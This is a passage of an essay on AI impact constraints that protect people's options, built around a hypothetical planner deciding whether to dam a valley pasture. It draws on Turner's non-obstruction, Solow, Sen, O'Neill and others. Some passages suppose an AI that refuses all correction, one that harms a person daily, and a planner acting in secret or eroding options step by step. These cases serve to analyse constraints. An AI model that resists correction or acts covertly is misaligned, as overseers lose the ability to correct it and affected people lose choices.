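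The standard also depends on how bad the world would be with the AI off. If a second AI would soon kill everyone anyway, every V_P(off) is close to zero, and Turner concedes that the first AI could then kill everyone without counting as obstructive. In a milder case, if a drought were about to end grazing on the valley floor, the last row would be 0% in both columns and the dam would meet the standard.

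A critic of the idea noticed the opposite problem. People may rush into something that serves one goal extremely well and rules out the rest. Suppose that, without the planner's advice, the town would lease the whole valley to a mining company forever. People who want mining wealth would score 95 out of 100, and people with any other goal would score 20. The planner knows of a plan that scores 94 for mining and 80 for everything else. Under strict non-obstruction, it can't tell the town about this plan, because the mining score would fall by a point. Turner agreed that this was a problem and suggested a small margin. If people only need to keep 98% of what they would have had, the mining score must be at least 93.1, so the planner can give its advice.

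The result also depends on how capable the planner assumes people are. A planner that overestimates them could put them in a position where a careful person does better than before but a single mistake ruins everything, and still estimate that it had obstructed nobody.

Turner offered non-obstruction to explain why people want AI systems that accept correction, not as a calculation for an AI to carry out. An AI can be non-obstructive or correctable without being both. It could greatly increase what everyone can do, then refuse all correction, and still be non-obstructive. Another AI might let anybody shut it down but hurt one random person a day. Turner still recommends building correctable AI, because it is hard to know beforehand whether an AI will leave people better off for a wide range of goals.

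### Replacing what is lost

Economists have a similar dispute about what one generation owes the next. Solow (1992), in *An Almost Practical Step toward Sustainability*, argued that a sustainable economy gives every later generation the option of being as well off as its predecessors. In his view, each generation must pass on a general capacity to produce well-being, which includes machines, knowledge and skills as well as minerals. He made an exception for a few unique things, such as Yosemite and the Lincoln Memorial, but thought it neither possible nor desirable to leave everything as we found it.

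He proposed charging a society for each unit of a resource it uses up. The charge is the unit's value minus the cost of extracting one more unit. Suppose a quarry in the valley sells 1,000 tonnes of stone at £50 a tonne, and the last tonne costs £30 to dig. The charge is then £20,000, and the valley keeps its capacity if it invests at least that much in turbines, schools or anything else equally productive.

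In form this is a very permissive option constraint, because it puts everything on a single scale and lets any gain offset any loss. It assumes that people can always replace a scarce resource with labour, machines or something renewable, even if this gets more and more expensive. It also assumes that prices reflect scarcity, an assumption Solow called a "semi-fiction".

Supporters of strong sustainability reply that some natural things have no substitute. DesRoches (2019), in *Some Truths Don't Matter*, examines four arguments for this view and rejects three:

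- Nobody can manufacture anything without nature. That may be true, but better techniques can reduce how much of it people need.
- Nature supplies the material and people supply the tools, like the bronze and the chisel behind a statue, and neither can do the other's job. DesRoches answers that machines can make more machines, and that this argument won't move anyone who expects better designs to overcome shortages.
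- People would never have bothered to make things if those things were perfect substitutes for what nature already provided. This overlooks that one thing can replace another in some situations and not in others.

The fourth argument concerns critical natural capital, which DesRoches defines as the conditions without which a person would soon die, such as a minimum of oxygen and water. These have no substitute with present technology. But Solow's followers would never let them run out either, because production and welfare depend on them, so DesRoches concludes that the two sides would recommend much the same policies.

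None of this helps the herders, who can survive without the pasture. Wider definitions of critical natural capital might help them. DesRoches (2020), in *On the Concept and Conservation of Critical Natural Capital*, lists one from the conservation agency English Nature that includes highly valued things that are irreplaceable because of their age or location. Other definitions include anything a group considers sacred. DesRoches worries that these definitions make too much of the environment critical.

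Treating such things as infinitely valuable creates a further problem. A plan with a 1% chance of destroying one and a plan with a 50% chance would both have an infinite expected loss, so the planner couldn't choose between them. DesRoches prefers to treat their value as infinite only relative to other goods.

Sen objected to Solow's single scale for another reason. In *Why we should preserve the spotted owl* (London Review of Books, 2004), he imagines future generations who are rich enough to maintain their overall standard of living despite dirty air, but who have lost the freedom to breathe fresh air. Similarly, a woman's wealth doesn't give smokers the right to blow smoke in her face. Sen wanted each generation to sustain people's freedoms, including the freedom to take part in decisions. A planner that built the dam in secret would therefore take that freedom from the town immediately,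 whatever benefits followed.

Sen's spotted owl example raises a harder problem for option constraints. He describes someone who thinks people should save the owl even though its extinction wouldn't affect anyone's standard of living. If the planner has to preserve her ability to safeguard what she values, it has to preserve the owls. So when people want a particular thing to survive, protecting their options also requires protecting a particular state of the world.

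The economist Wilfred Beckerman replied to Sen's essay in a letter to the London Review of Books, writing that scarcity raises a material's price, which increases supply and reduces demand. He later accepted that the market alone won't restore the ozone layer or fish stocks. A planner that used prices to check whether it had replaced what it took would therefore do better with timber than with a shared river.

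### People attached to a place or a practice

O'Neill's *Life Beyond Capital* illustrates the limits of replacement with a joke about the actress Zsa Zsa Gabor, who keeps her husband young by getting a new one every five years. In the joke, she values whoever is her husband (what philosophers call valuing *de dicto*), whereas most people value the particular person they married (valuing *de re*). Similarly, someone who only wants to drive in a nail can use any hammer, but someone who wants the hammer their father left them won't accept a substitute.

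O'Neill points out that sustainability requires people to treat some things as replaceable and others as irreplaceable. People can replace coal with wind power because they aren't attached to particular lumps of coal. But a dam that produces clean energy can destroy a place that people wouldn't exchange for another. When a dam threatened villages in India's Narmada valley, one resident asked what the state would pay for the river and "the joy of living beside her". O'Neill argues that no payment or new job can replace this, because living by the river is part of a good life for these people, not just a means to one.

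The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a general bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something better could replace them. He had three grounds, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *Finding Oneself in the Other*: a thing may matter to people because of their relationship with it, it may have value as the particular thing it is, and people should sometimes accept what they are given without trying to reshape it.

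Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, thinks that Cohen's principle, a bias towards every existing valuable thing, protects too much, since nobody has a reason to keep a sandcastle for ever or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. The principle can also protect the wrong thing. If an Oxford college became a record label and somebody could change it back, the principle would count in favour of keeping the label. Samuel Scheffler instead argues that people have reason to preserve the valuable things that they themselves value. Nebel prefers a third view, which supports preserving beings for whom things can be good or bad, out of concern for their good.

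Scheffler's view is probably the easiest for a planner to apply, because the planner can ask people what they are attached to. The pasture would count because the herders value it, while an identical pasture that nobody had ever seen would not. But nearly every place has somebody who loves it, so if any attachment could block a project, most building would stop, including wind farms. Solow's short list of exceptions avoids this but leaves out most of what individuals love.

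The planner could also wait until the present herders retire before flooding the pasture. The herders could then keep the life they know, but their children would have thirty years to become attached to it too. A delay would also not address part of what the Narmada resident was defending, which was land that the villagers' ancestors had cleared and settled.

### Losses that accumulate

A planner could also flood the pasture gradually. If a rule forbade raising the water by thirty metres at once, the planner could raise it by thirty centimetres a hundred times. Similarly, if a rule lets each project reduce people's options by up to 1%, compared with the situation just before that project, 100 projects could all obey the rule and together leave about 37% of the original options (0.99¹⁰⁰).

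Stepwise inaction works this way because it uses a new baseline for every action. According to Turner and colleagues, using the starting state as the baseline assumes that somebody has already arranged the world to suit people's goals, while stepwise inaction assumes that people and other processes keep rearranging it in response to the AI. The second assumption is reasonable for a herder who can move his animals to another field, but not for one who has no fields left.

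A penalty restrains the planner more than a cap on each step, because the penalties add up. At 1% a step, the penalties for a hundred steps total λ. But the planner will still take all hundred steps if the reward from each one exceeds its penalty.

With a fixed baseline, the planner may reduce options to no more than 1% below their first-day level. This stops the drift, but the baseline becomes outdated. A list of options from 1990 would protect people's ability to find a phone box but not their access to the internet. A fixed baseline also leaves later gains unprotected. If people's options grow from 100 to 200 over the decades, a floor of 99 lets the planner remove 101 of them. Raising the floor at every new high would protect those gains, but then a brief boom in a town could bind the planner to that level for ever.

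The baseline could instead be updated only at a public review every ten years, with losses between reviews limited to 5%. If the full 5% is lost each decade and every review resets the baseline to what is left, about 60% of the original options remain after a century. The reviews help only if the public can reject a decade's losses and have the planner restore them, and people who have got used to having fewer options may not ask. The limit also has to cover all AI systems together. A hundred planners, each allowed to remove 1% of the remaining options a year, could leave people with 37% of their options after a single year.

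### Irreversible change and people not yet born

A loss can be restored only if the change that caused it is reversible, but a ban on all irreversible changes would forbid even ordinary acts such as eating breakfast. Any irreversible act puts some goal out of reach, if only the goal of keeping things exactly as they were. Turner thinks such acts needn't hinder most of the goals that matter.

Irreversible losses still deserve extra caution, because people may learn later what they have lost. Suppose the dam is worth 20 if the planner builds it now and 16 if the planner waits ten years, because waiting gives up the 4 it would have provided in that time. By then the town will know whether the pasture is worth 30 or nothing, which are equally likely.

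| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Keep the pasture whatever happens | 15 |
| Build a permanent dam now | 20 |
| Wait ten years, then keep the pasture or build | ½ × 30 + ½ × 16 = 23 |
| Build now, but so that the town can remove the dam and restore the pasture | 4 + 23 = 27 |

A planner that considered only the first two plans would build the permanent dam. Once it considers waiting, the permanent dam is no longer the best choice, and a dam that the town could remove for free would be better still. So a rule that adds an extra penalty for irreversible losses need not prevent a transformation, and often just favours a version that people can undo. To return to its old way of life, the town would also need to remember how to herd. Waiting can also do permanent harm, for instance if a patient dies because the clinic has no electricity.

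People not yet born will live with irreversible changes the longest. The United Nations Development Programme (2011) held that people alive today have no greater claim on the Earth's resources than people born a hundred or a thousand years from now. Discounting conflicts with this view. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 per year, an option available in a century counts for 37% as much as the same option today, and one available in five centuries counts for less than 1%. Solow used a small discount rate in his model, but described it as a concession to human weakness or a technical convenience.

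A dam also affects who will exist, because it changes where people work and whom they meet, and so which children they have. A woman born in the valley in 2100 may exist only because of the dam, in which case it hasn't left her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. A rule that compares each person's options with those the same person would have had without the AI gives people like her almost no protection. Solow's duty avoids the problem because it is owed to whoever lives in the valley in 2100.

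This makes large changes easier to justify to future people than to present ones. People born after the flood will never have known the pasture, so good substitutes may be nearly all that most of them need. They could still object to foul air, as Sen says, however rich they were. They might also object that their great-grandparents left them no choice about the valley, which is another reason to build a dam that they could take down.

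### What makes a rule restrictive or permissive

A rule is most restrictive when any single loss is enough to block a project, and it becomes more restrictive as projects grow. Suppose a project has a 0.5% chance of causing any given person a loss that nothing replaces, independently of the others. If it affects ten people, the chance that nobody suffers such a loss is about 95%. If it affects 1,000, the chance is under 1%. The rule would therefore often allow a project the size of a house improvement, but almost never one that changes a whole town.

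Many of these vetoes disappear if a person's gains can make up for her own losses. If one person's gains can also make up for another's, the rest disappear too, and the rule allows a project of any size as long as the total rises. A rule that sets a floor for each person falls between these extremes. Tolerating small losses also makes a rule more permissive, but they can add up to a large loss if the baseline is reset after each change.

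Describing options more narrowly makes set inclusion, which requires keeping every existing option, stricter because people have more options to lose, but it can make a rule that only counts options looser by inflating the total. Penalizing an AI for gains in its own ability restricts large projects even when everyone would benefit, since an AI that builds a power station can usually do more afterwards.

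Whether a rule that protects people's options permits large transformations depends on how it treats losses, how it describes options and which baseline it uses. Suppose a planner is making changes to a valley that has trout, a pasture and a path between them. If the rule forbids the loss of any option, describes options narrowly and always compares against the options people had at the start, it would protect all three features, much as a constraint on the state of the valley would. If the rule instead lets gains offset losses, describes options broadly and updates the baseline as the valley changes, the planner could replace everything there, including every option people had at the start.
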